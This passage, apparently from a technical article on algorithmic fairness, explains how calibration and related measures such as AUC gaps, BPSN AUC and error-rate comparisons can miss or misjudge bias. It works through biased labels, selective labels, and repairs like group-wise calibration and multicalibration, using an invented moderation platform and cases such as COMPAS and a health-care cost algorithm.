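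The flat score of 0.196 is an extreme case of the same problem. It is far too low for the 20 posts that the original classifier scored 0.9. Discarding useful information makes the scores wrong for a subgroup that the information would have identified. Testing many overlapping groups, as multicalibration requires, can reveal such errors, but only if the auditor has the data that define the subgroup.

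### What other threshold-free measures detect

Several other measures need no decision threshold, and some of them detect uninformative scores. The table shows them for four sets of scores for the invented platform. In the first three columns, group A keeps its calibrated scores. Group B has its original scores in the first column, 0.196 for every post in the second, and raised scores in the third: 0.2 instead of 0.1, 0.5 instead of 0.3, 0.8 instead of 0.6 and 0.95 instead of 0.9. In the last column, a different classifier gives a score of 0.8 to 80% of the bullying posts and 20% of the harmless posts in each group, and 0.2 to the rest.

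| | Original scores | Group B flat | Group B raised | Different classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally calibrated | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AUC within group A / within group B | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.81 / 0.50 | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| Chance that A's bullying outranks B's harmless posts / B's bullying outranks A's | 0.89 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| Average score of bullying posts, A / B | 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.54 / 0.20 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
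| Average score of harmless posts, A / B | 0.24 / 0.16 | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.32 / 0.32 |
| Mean squared error, A / B | 0.156 / 0.126 | 0.156 / 0.158 | 0.156 / 0.144 | 0.160 / 0.160 |

None of these measures can detect the difference between teenagers and adults, because they use only each group's totals.

**AUC within a group** is the best way to detect flat scores, since it falls to 0.5 when they carry no information. But it depends only on the order of the scores, so raising group B's scores without reordering them leaves its AUC at 0.74, even though only 30% of the posts that now score 0.5 are bullying.

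Two groups can also have equal AUCs and still be treated unequally. The AUC is 0.71 in both groups after the merger that made the platform remove 600 posts from group A and none from group B. Moslemi and Milani found a real example in a program that matches publication records. Its AUC was 93.3% for records with a female author and 93.9% for the rest. The two groups' error rates differed at particular thresholds, but the differences went in opposite directions and cancelled out in the AUC. Instead of comparing AUCs, they propose adding up the absolute gaps in error rates over all thresholds. That measure would detect the unequal treatment after the merger, but it is zero for the classifier in the last column of the table, even though that classifier's score of 0.8 means a 67% chance of bullying in group A and 49% in group B.

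**AUC across groups.** Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, developed measures for classifiers that detect toxic comments. Their groups are the identities that a comment mentions, not the people who write it. Besides the AUC within each group, they compute two others:

- *BPSN AUC* (background positive, subgroup negative) is the chance that a toxic comment from the rest of the data outranks a harmless comment that mentions the group. A low value warns of false positives.
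- *BNSP AUC* (background negative, subgroup positive) is the chance that a toxic comment mentioning the group outranks a harmless comment from the rest. A low value warns of false negatives.

An early version of Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, was tested on simple sentences built from templates. Among sentences containing the word "homosexual", it separated toxic from harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.98. But its BPSN (background positive, subgroup negative) AUC, which compares harmless sentences containing the word with toxic sentences without it, was 0.43. This means that the harmless sentences scored higher more often than not. Comparing sentences only within each group would have missed this bias. In a later version, the BPSN AUC was 0.91.

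These measures detect only scores that are in the wrong order. If every harmless post in group A scored 0.1, every harmless post in group B scored 0.4, and all bullying posts scored 0.8, all three AUCs would be 1, even though none of the posts at 0.4 would be bullying. Borkan and colleagues therefore add two *average equality gaps*, which would detect this shift. One compares the ranks of toxic comments in the group with those of other toxic comments, and the other does the same for harmless comments. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that none of the five measures detects a group's scores being more spread out around the same average.

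A method that improves the ranking can make calibration worse. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a toxicity classifier on comments collected by Borkan and colleagues, and then a second with more weight on rare combinations of identity and label. For comments that mention white people, the BPSN AUC, a measure of ranking, rose from 0.78 to 0.88. But their expected calibration error went from 8 points above that of comments mentioning no identity to 23 points above. The share of harmless comments in this group that scored above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%, and a platform that automatically removes high-scoring comments would delete them. The group had only 276 test comments, so chance could account for much of the original 8-point gap, but it is unlikely to explain such a large increase on the same comments.

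Surana also tried a training method that focuses on whichever group has the largest errors. The calibration error became about equal for all groups, because it rose to 12 points even for comments that mention no identity. An auditor who only compared the groups' calibration errors would have passed the model.

A gap in the AUCs across groups is also hard to interpret. In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) trained a model on the COMPAS data that was calibrated for both races and had similar AUCs within each, 0.74 for Black defendants and 0.70 for white defendants. It ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who committed a violent crime only 60% of the time. With the races reversed, the figure was 81%. They conclude that the errors put Black defendants at a disadvantage.

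That disadvantage is real if officials use the ranking to decide whom to release. But it doesn't show that the scores are wrong. The invented platform's original scores are calibrated and have an even larger gap, 0.89 against 0.63, because the base rates differ. Raising group B's scores almost closes the gap but overstates the risk of every post in the group. Optimizing for this measure could therefore make a good score worse.

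*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* defines two balance conditions, which require the groups to have equal average scores among positives and equal average scores among negatives. When group B's scores become flat, the gap between the groups' average scores on bullying posts grows from 18 to 35 points, which is a useful warning. But the gap on harmless posts shrinks from 8 points to 4, so someone who checked only those posts would think the useless score was fairer. The classifier in the last column passes both conditions but is miscalibrated in both groups.

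Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a weather forecast to argue that failing these conditions need not be unfair. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. City B gets a 20% chance on each day, and it rains on two. The mayor of city A complains that its sunny days were given an 80% chance of rain, while city B's were given only 20%. But nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. This argument is convincing if the forecaster used all the available information, but not if the forecaster ignored a satellite image that would have identified the sunny days.

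Mean squared error falls when scores become better calibrated or more informative, so it can compare two classifiers on the same group. It compares groups poorly because it also depends on the base rate. On the invented platform, the two groups' errors are 0.156 and 0.126 with the original scores, but almost identical once group B's scores are uninformative.

In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) rejected calibration as a fairness test for a Google classifier that enforces a product policy, arguing that it "does not reflect the experience of users". They compared false positive rates instead and found that the classifier wrongly flagged two groups 5.3 and 2.18 times as often as everyone else. To see how much of this was due to harder cases, they compared items that human raters had given similar average verdicts. One group had more items close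 to the policy line, which explained part of its gap but not all of it. This check depends on a threshold, but it can help show whether the classifier models a group poorly or the group's cases are harder to judge. Beutel and colleagues also had to assume that the raters were unbiased.

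## What if the labels that give the true rate are biased?

Conditional calibration compares scores with recorded outcomes. If the records are biased and the score reproduces the bias, the score passes the test. Bakalar and colleagues point out that equal error rates have the same weakness, because they also depend on the labels being correct.

Suppose reviewers on the invented platform label group A's posts correctly but record 20% more bullying posts in group B than actually exist. A classifier trained on these labels learns the reviewers' error. The result in group B could look like this.

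| Score | Posts in group B | Recorded as bullying | Actually bullying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 700 | 70 (10%) | 58 (8%) |
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 50 (25%) |
| 0.6 | 80 | 48 (60%) | 40 (50%) |
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 (90%) | 15 (75%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 196 | 163 |

According to the records, the classifier is perfectly calibrated, but a post that scores 0.6 has a 60% chance of being bullying in group A and a 50% chance in group B. With a threshold of 0.5, the platform expects 34 of the 100 posts it removes from group B to be harmless, but 45 are. Labelling more posts the same way would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

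The test can also fail a classifier whose scores are accurate. If a classifier gave group B's posts their true probabilities of being bullying, the reviewers would label 60% of the posts that scored 0.5 as bullying. An auditor would conclude that this score was 10 points too low, and raising it to 0.6 would add the reviewers' bias to the classifier.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates biased labels for one group. The predictor stayed calibrated against those labels no matter how strong the bias was.

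### A score for cost used as a score for need

A widely studied case comes from American health care. Health systems run "care management" programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

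The researchers had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used each patient's claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

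Because the score was a ranking, the researchers checked whether Black and White patients with the same score had the same average cost, which the algorithm predicted, and whether they had the same average health, which the programme was meant to improve.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
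| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and white patients' costs were within about 4% of each other, so an auditor who had only the costs would have passed the algorithm. But at the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. At the same score, they also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

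Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so a score that predicted cost accurately underestimated Black patients' need for care. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes could reduce the care that Black patients received.

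To estimate how many places Black patients lost because of this, the researchers simulated a selection without the gap in health. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But the simulation swapped patients using illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was trying to predict, which no algorithm could have known in advance. When the researchers trained new models, the highest-scoring 3% of patients were 14.1% Black if the model predicted cost and 26.7% if it predicted chronic conditions. Changing the label nearly doubled the share, a large effect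 but much smaller than the simulated one.

Doctors made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black, which was 19.2%. It would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because it counts only diagnosed conditions, and people get a diagnosis only if they see a doctor. If Black patients had less access to doctors, the count would miss some of their illness, so the real gap may have been larger.

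### Three faults and the evidence that reveals them

The cost score is an example of only one of the ways in which labels can mislead an auditor.

| Fault | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The label measures the wrong thing | Medical cost used as a measure of need | A more direct measure of what the decision is about |
| The label measures the right thing, but people record it unequally | Arrests used as a record of offences, or moderators' judgements of posts | A more accurate record for a sample of cases, such as expert labels |
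| People learn the outcome only in some cases | Repayment, which a bank sees only for loans it grants | Outcomes for a random sample of the cases that usually go unobserved |

The distinction matters because evidence that reveals one fault can miss another. Auditing the hospital's accounts would have confirmed that the costs were correct.

### When the label measures the wrong thing

A better measure can also show how much of a gap comes from the label. Modenesi and colleagues reexamined the health-care case using synthetic data that the original researchers had released. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The predictions averaged 1.35 conditions, close to the actual average of 1.36, but they underestimated the number by 0.65 more for Black patients than for White patients.

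Part of the gap arose because the score underestimated illness in everyone with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and Black patients were more likely to be in that group. But even within the group, the score underestimated Black patients' illness by an additional 0.61 conditions. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their label. The gap was about 0.6 conditions when the label was cost and 0.13 when it was the number of conditions. These figures come from synthetic data, but they support the original explanation that the label caused most of the problem.

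Often there is no better measure than the biased labels. For such cases, *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes testing whether a score predicts something it shouldn't, such as race, at least as well as it predicts acceptable measures of the target. The test recalibrates the score separately for each outcome, then compares the prediction errors.

Coston tried this test on a model that used admission test scores and college grades to predict who would get above-median grades in the first year of law school. The model passed for gender but not for race. Its AUC was 0.89 for predicting whether a student was white, 0.76 for passing the bar exam and only 0.63 for first-year grades. A version trained to hide race didn't pass either.

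The AUCs are better evidence than the test itself. In this data 93% of students are white, so predicting a 93% chance of being white for every student would give smaller errors on average than the best uninformed guess about an evenly split outcome, such as above-median grades. Recalibration doesn't remove this advantage, so a score with no information about race could fail too. Coston treats a failure as inconclusive. A pass is also limited evidence, since a score can predict cost better than it predicts race and still have the wrong target.

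No statistical test can establish what a decision should depend on. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to document who chose the target, which alternatives they considered and why the label represents the goal. In the health-care case, such documentation would have made the difference between cost and need explicit.

### When people record the outcome unequally

Rearrest is a biased record of reoffending if the police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) shows that a score that is fair for rearrest can then be unfair for reoffending. Nobody knows how many offenders the police missed, so the researchers calculate how many missed offenders would be enough to overturn a finding.

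They apply this to COMPAS, the score whose defenders said a high rating was about equally reliable for both races. For simplicity, they assume the police missed only white reoffenders and arrested nobody wrongly. Among defendants rated 5 or more in ProPublica's data, 505 of the 854 white defendants (59%) were rearrested, compared with 63% of Black defendants. If 33 of the other 349 white defendants had reoffended without being caught, the two rates would be equal. With any more, a high rating would mean a higher risk for white defendants than for Black defendants. Those 33 people are 1.3% of all white defendants in the data.

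A larger bias wouldn't necessarily eliminate the gap in error rates. Suppose white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants, and the recorded rates differ only because the police missed some white reoffenders. The researchers' formulas then give a range for each error rate, depending on how COMPAS had rated the people the police missed.

| | White defendants, recorded | White defendants, if both groups reoffend equally often | Black defendants |
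|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 5% to 29% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 37% to 60% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 59% to 94% | 63% |

Black defendants would still have more false positives and fewer false negatives than white defendants. Unequal base rates could no longer explain the difference, so the case against COMPAS would be stronger than it appears from the recorded figures.

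The direction of the bias is not obvious in advance. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato et al., 2021) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police arrest Black Americans for drug offences more than twice as often. For assault and robbery, however, it found that arrest rates were generally higher for white offenders, possibly because police put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims. An auditor who adjusted all arrest figures in the same direction could therefore make them less accurate.

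One way to find such a bias is to use an outcome that depends less on the police. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, expresses more confidence in studies of missed court dates or broken parole conditions than in studies of rearrest. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends checking whether a conclusion holds for several such outcomes. Agreement across outcomes is reassuring, but missing a court date is not the same as committing a crime, so this check may replace a biased label with one that measures the wrong thing.

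### Testing the people who label posts

A platform can test its labels more directly because someone else can read the same posts. Bakalar and colleagues ask an expert in the written policy to relabel a sample of posts that ordinary reviewers labelled. They treat the expert's answers as correct and count the reviewers' false positives and false negatives for each group.

Easy cases can make a comparison of the reviewers' error rates misleading, as they can for a classifier. The researchers therefore want to know the reviewers' implied threshold, the probability of bullying at which a reviewer starts to label a post as bullying. For a classifier, the researchers can look at posts near the decision threshold, but a reviewer gives only a yes or a no. They therefore infer the reviewers' threshold with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s.

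The theory assumes that a reviewer who reads a post forms an overall impression, called the *signal*, of how much it looks like bullying. The reviewer labels the post as bullying if the signal is above a personal cut-off, t. Signals from harmless posts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Signals from bullying posts follow the same curve shifted up by a distance d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"). A large d′ means the reviewer can easily tell the two kinds of post apart.

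False positives are harmless posts above the cut-off, and false negatives are bullying posts below it. If Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve below x, then

FPR = 1 − Φ(t) and FNR = Φ(t − d′).

With two equations and two unknowns, the error rates determine both quantities:

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) and d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. The cut-off t is on the scale of the signal, so it has to be converted into a probability. If p is the group's base rate according to the experts, the cost ratio that would justify the reviewer's decisions is

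c = (1 − p)/p × exp(d′²/2 − t × d′),

and the implied threshold is 1/(1 + c), as it is for a classifier.

Suppose the experts find that 34% of group A's posts and 19.6% of group B's are bullying, and that the reviewers have the same error rates for both groups. The last column shows what would happen if they applied group A's standard to group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B, at group A's standard |
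|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 31% |
| Cut-off, t | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.63 |
| Separation, d′ | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Cost ratio, c | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Implied threshold | 45% | 28% | 45% |

Reviewers apply a double standard even though the error rates are equal. They label a post by group B as bullying when there is at least a 28% chance that it is, but require at least a 45% chance for group A.

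They also distort the labels. Out of 1,000 posts in each group, the reviewers record 338 bullying posts in group A, where there are 340, but 237 in group B, where there are 196. The group B count is 21% too high, about the same bias as in the example at the start. Applying group A's standard to group B would be fairer to the people who wrote the posts, but the reviewers would then record only about 176 bullying posts there, 10% too few. So even consistent reviewers can produce labels that are unsuitable for a calibration test.

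An auditor can correct the recorded share with the measured error rates:

true share = (recorded share − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

For group B as labelled, this gives (0.237 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.196, the correct figure. To check calibration at one score, the auditor needs the reviewers' error rates for posts with that score, because some posts are harder to review than others. Comparing the scores directly with expert labels is simpler if there are enough of them.

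### Where the method fails

The method can estimate the wrong threshold when signals don't follow two bell curves of equal width. Bakalar and colleagues give the example of posts that are either obviously bullying, obviously harmless or ambiguous. The error can be small. If group B also wrote 804 birthday greetings that every reviewer labelled correctly, the false positive rate would halve to 5% and the estimated threshold would fall from 28% to 25%. The estimate should stay at 28%, because the reviewers treated every other post as before.

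A low d′ is also hard to interpret, because the method can't show why reviewers struggle with a group's posts. The posts may be ambiguous, the reviewers may not know the dialect, or they may rush because they care less about getting those posts right. Extending the method to model how long each decision takes might help detect rushing.

The experts may be biased too, as Facebook's *How we’re using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021) acknowledges. The company's tool compares reviewers with experts, so it can't detect a bias they share. Because the experts apply the written policy, their labels can't show that the policy omits a kind of abuse that one group suffers more than others.

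The evidence is weaker still without experts to provide correct labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests labels that mark regions of images, with no correct labels for comparison. Its method worked when the errors formed a pattern distinguishable from the images. When a subtle bias affected about 4% of pixels, the estimated error rate for one group changed only from 10.1% to 9.9%. The paper treats such estimates as signs of possible bias rather than measurements of it.

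Collecting more labels from the same people does not make up for bias in the labels. In experiments reported in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), having few examples from a disadvantaged group had no clear effect on fairness, but wrongly flipping even a small share of the group's labels reduced it. Adding more examples from the group sometimes reduced it further.

### When only some outcomes are known

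A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*. It also arises in bail decisions, where a court never learns whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date if released. In medicine, doctors test the patients they suspect of having a disease, so the patients with a confirmed diagnosis are not a random sample. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces concern about the problem in medicine back to 1983.

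Missing outcomes can bias a calibration test when decision-makers use information that the score lacks. Suppose a bank's score correctly gives 200 applicants in each of two groups a 30% chance of default. Half of the applicants in each group have steady jobs and would default 10% of the time, and the other half would default 50% of the time. The loan officers approve everyone in group A, but only the applicants with steady jobs in group B. Since the bank only records defaults for approved applicants, its records show a default rate of 30% in group A and 10% in group B. An auditor would conclude that the score was far too high for group B, when the difference actually came from the loan officers' stricter standard.

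Without further assumptions, we can only narrow the true default rate at this score to a range. In group B, 10 of the 100 borrowers defaulted, and anywhere from none to all of the 100 rejected applicants might have defaulted if they had received loans. The group's true default rate at this score is therefore between 5% and 55%.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study what an auditor can still establish. For some measures of accuracy and fairness, they can sometimes construct an algorithm that is more accurate for both groups than the one in use and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Exact answers require two assumptions. People with the same recorded characteristics must have the same chance of a positive outcome whether or not anyone observed it, and every kind of person must have some chance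 of being observed. An auditor can then give more weight to borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants. In the example, this reweighting would fail even if the bank had recorded everyone's employment, because no applicant in group B without a steady job got a loan.

Many lenders fill the gaps with predictions instead. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, calculate the error this introduces when someone compares how many people in each group could repay:

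measured gap = true gap + (r_B × e_B − r_A × e_A).

Here the gap is group B's repayment rate minus group A's, r is the share of a group that the bank rejects, and e is how far the predictions overstate the repayment rate of those it rejects. If the bank rejects 60% of group B and 40% of group A, and the predictions overstate repayment by 15 points for the rejected members of B and 5 points for those of A, the error in the gap is 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 5 = 7 points. If group A's true repayment rate were 7 points higher than group B's, the measured gap would be zero.

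Leaving rejected applicants out of the audit doesn't solve the problem either. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that equality among accepted applicants doesn't guarantee equality among all applicants. For example, one common measure is the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan. If the auditor counts only people who got a loan, that share is 100% in every group.

The most convincing evidence comes from approving a few randomly chosen applicants whom the bank would normally reject. If the bank in the example lent to 20 of group B's applicants without steady jobs, about 10 would default, and the auditor would see that the score was not too harsh. These loans cost the bank money, and some defaults also hurt the borrowers. Blattner and Nelson used rejected mortgage applicants' repayment of other debts, which is cheaper but less direct evidence.

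In medicine, a random experiment may not be an option. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with neurological patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. Experts estimated what would have happened, and the researchers evaluated these uncertain cases separately from those with a known outcome. This is sensible because a model that agrees with the experts may only have learned to reproduce their mistakes.

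## Why do classifiers become miscalibrated for a group, and what repairs it?

When the labels are accurate, classifiers are often close to calibrated for each group without being designed to be, because ordinary training penalises miscalibration. In the inflated version of the two-group example, 45% of group B's posts that score 0.6 are bullying. Lowering their score to 0.45 reduces the average squared error on those posts by 0.15², or 0.0225. A program that searches for the most accurate scores will make this change if it can distinguish group B's posts from group A's.

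Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt formalize this idea in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*. They compare a classifier with an ideal score, the true share of positives among people with the same features and group. The classifier's *excess loss* is how much its average error exceeds the ideal score's. They prove that, for squared error, the average gap between the scores and each group's actual rates is at most four times the square root of the excess loss.

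The factor of four also covers violations of sufficiency. For calibration alone, the limit is tighter, and the average size of the calibration gaps can't exceed the square root of the excess loss. This follows because the excess loss is the average squared difference between the classifier's score and the ideal score, while the calibration gap at each score in each group is the average signed difference.

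A low excess loss protects small groups less than large ones. If the excess loss is 0.0001, the average gap is at most 1 percentage point. But a group that makes up 1% of the population could account for all of the excess, in which case its scores could be off by 10 percentage points.

In a test of the theory on records of 48,842 people, logistic regression was used to predict who earned more than $50,000. The scores were approximately calibrated by sex and by race, and only slightly less so when the model didn't receive those features. With more training data, the groups' rates of earning more than $50,000 at each score moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome did not close.

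Passing the calibration test is therefore weak evidence that anyone cared about fairness, since a company that trains only for accuracy will often pass. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt conclude that calibration is an appropriate fairness criterion only where we would expect ordinary machine learning, given enough data, to be fair. Failing is more informative because it means something went wrong in training or changed afterwards.

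### What goes wrong in training

For squared error, the researchers split the excess loss into three parts, each with its own cause:

- **Too little data.** The classifier is worse than the best one of its type.
- **Too simple a model.** Even the best classifier of its type doesn't make full use of the features.
- **Missing information.** People with the same features have different risks depending on their group, and the features don't reveal the group.

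Suppose a nickname appears in 200 posts by group A, 60% of which are bullying, and in 80 posts by group B, 45% of which are bullying. A model that can't combine the nickname with the writer's language has to give all 280 posts the same score. The most accurate score is 0.56, which is 4 points too low for group A and 11 points too high for group B. The smaller group gets the larger error because it has less influence on the average, and more data in the same proportions won't change this.

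Missing information can make even the best available score wrong. In the earlier example of teenagers and adults in group B, 40% of the teenagers' posts that scored 0.6 were bullying, compared with 80% of the adults'. If nothing in the data reveals the writer's age, no score does better than 0.6, which is 20 points off for both.

Some types of model also produce poor probabilities for everyone. Naive Bayes, for example, treats related features as independent evidence, which tends to make its scores too extreme. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, used it on a medical survey. Naive Bayes had an expected calibration error of 28 points overall and 54 in the worst group, compared with 2 and 11 for logistic regression.

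### Removing information about the group

Some developers try to prevent bias by training a model so that nobody can recover a person's group from its internal representation of that person. Parikh and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To create large differences in base rates, they deleted half of the positive cases in the group with the lower rate (women, in the X-ray data) from both the training and test data.

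The table shows the gap between the two groups' average errors, in percentage points. The ordinary models didn't receive the group as an input. The second column gives the AUC for predicting the group from their internal representations.

| Data | AUC for recovering the group | Calibration gap, ordinary model | Calibration gap after removing group information |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, edema | 0.98 | 1 | 10 |
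| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.98 | 1 | 7 |
| Adult incomes | 0.93 | 2 | 23 |
| Communities and crime | 0.79 | 23 | 55 |
| Dutch census | 0.77 | 22 | 44 |
| COMPAS | 0.68 | 13 | 24 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.63 | 8 | 11 |

Removing the information increased the gap in every case. The method pushes both groups towards the same distribution of scores, so their average scores can't match both base rates when those differ.

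The ordinary models also fit the theory. Their gaps were only 1 or 2 points where the group was easy to recover, and 8 to 23 points where it was harder. This evidence is only suggestive, because the data sets also differ in how far apart the base rates are.

A less strict method makes the groups look alike only among people with the same outcome. It did less damage but still increased the calibration gap in all seven cases.

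### Base rates that change after training

A classifier can also become miscalibrated without anyone altering it. Suppose half of group B's bullying posts at each score disappear, while its harmless posts stay the same.

| Score | Bullying in group B before | Bullying in group B after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70 of 700 (10%) | 35 of 665 (5%) |
| 0.3 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 170 (18%) |
| 0.6 | 48 of 80 (60%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
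| 0.9 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

Every score is now too high. But at a threshold of 0.5, the platform still removes 34 of the 804 harmless posts and misses 66% of the bullying ones, so a team that monitored only error rates would not notice the miscalibration.

Parikh and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment. They trained models on data in which the groups had equal base rates, then tested them on data in which those rates differed by increasing amounts. The calibration gap between the groups grew as the base rates moved further apart. With the gentler method, the gap in error rates stayed small, at 5 points before the change in base rates and 3 points after the largest change.

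If the team knows the new base rate, it can correct the scores without retraining. It multiplies the odds at each score by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, which is 0.5 in this example. A score of 0.6 has odds of 1.5, so the new odds are 0.75 and the new score is 0.43. This works only if the remaining bullying posts resemble the ones that disappeared. If one kind of bullying has vanished and another hasn't, the team needs new labels.

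### A separate map for each group

The most direct repair is to convert each group's scores separately:

1. Collect labelled posts that the team didn't use to train the classifier, and sort them by group.
2. In each group, estimate the share of bullying posts at each score.
3. Replace every new post's score with the estimate for its group.

For the inflated group B, the map lowers every score, for example from 0.6 to 0.45, while group A's scores stay as they are.

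When there are too many different scores to estimate the rate for each, the team can fit a curve. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. *Isotonic regression* fits a staircase that never goes down, which can correct more complicated errors but needs more data. In the version of group B where the bullying rates were 8%, 36%, 70% and 60%, the staircase can't fall from 70% to 60%, so isotonic regression merges the top two scores into 0.68, which is correct for those 100 posts taken together.

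A single calibration map for the whole population can't correct an error that affects only one group. Salvador and colleagues confirmed this for face verification, where a single map left the bias between ethnic groups in place.

### Clusters instead of groups

An organisation may not know who belongs to which group. Salvador and colleagues mention privacy, the cost of collecting the data and the fact that ethnicity doesn't divide neatly into categories. Their method, FairCal, therefore makes a map for each cluster of similar faces:

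1. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and a standard algorithm sorts the photographs into clusters with similar numbers.
2. In each cluster, the method fits a curve that converts the similarity of two photographs into the probability that they show the same person.
3. For a new pair, it applies the curve for the photographs' cluster. If they belong to different clusters, it takes a weighted average of the two results.

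At a threshold that falsely matched 5% of all pairs of different people, the original system was 15 times as likely to falsely match Black people as white people. FairCal reduced the ratio to 1.2, compared with 1.7 for the best earlier method of correcting an existing model. This is a large improvement, but better calibration doesn't always bring groups' error rates closer together.

Clustering helps only to the extent that it separates people whose scores need different corrections. If a cluster mixes two such groups, both get the same calibration map, and the miscalibration remains within the cluster.

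### Correcting overlapping groups

Separate maps are awkward when groups overlap, since a teenager in group B would have one map for age and another for language. Multicalibration algorithms handle this with a loop. The original version, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, works roughly as follows:

1. Choose the groups, the score ranges and the largest error to tolerate.
2. Using labelled data, look for a group and score range in which the average score differs too much from the share of positives.
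3. Shift the scores of those cases by the difference.
4. Repeat until no group and range exceeds the tolerance.

The loop has to repeat because correcting one group can miscalibrate another. Suppose teenagers wrote half of the posts scoring 0.6 in each group. In group A, 60% of these posts are bullying, among teenagers and adults alike. In group B, 40% of the teenagers' posts and 50% of the adults' posts are bullying, or 45% overall. The table shows how many percentage points each group's average score is above or below its bullying rate if the loop starts with teenagers and treats scores from 0.4 to 0.7 as one range.

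| | Start | After correcting teenagers | After correcting group A | After correcting group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 5.7 | 0 | 2.0 | −1.4 |
| Adults | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Group A | 0 | −2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Group B | 15.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 0 |

Group A's scores were correct until the first correction made them too low. With a tolerance of 2 points, the loop stops after three corrections. If it had started with group B, which had the largest error, one correction would have been enough.

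The loop has to end because every correction reduces the average squared error on the data it uses. Shifting the scores of a fraction w of all cases by d reduces the error by w × d², and the error can't fall below zero. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that this improvement makes the model more complex. The program also has to save its corrections and apply them in the same order to score new cases, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes.

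### Multicalibration at Meta

Meta's method, *MCGrad*, searches for the errors using standard software for *gradient boosting*, which builds a series of small decision trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones. MCGrad gives the trees the original classifier's score as an extra feature. A tree can then pick out, for example, posts in one language that score between 0.5 and 0.7, and adjust their scores. Engineers only have to list relevant features, such as age and country. They don't have to define every group, a task many engineers at Meta had found difficult.

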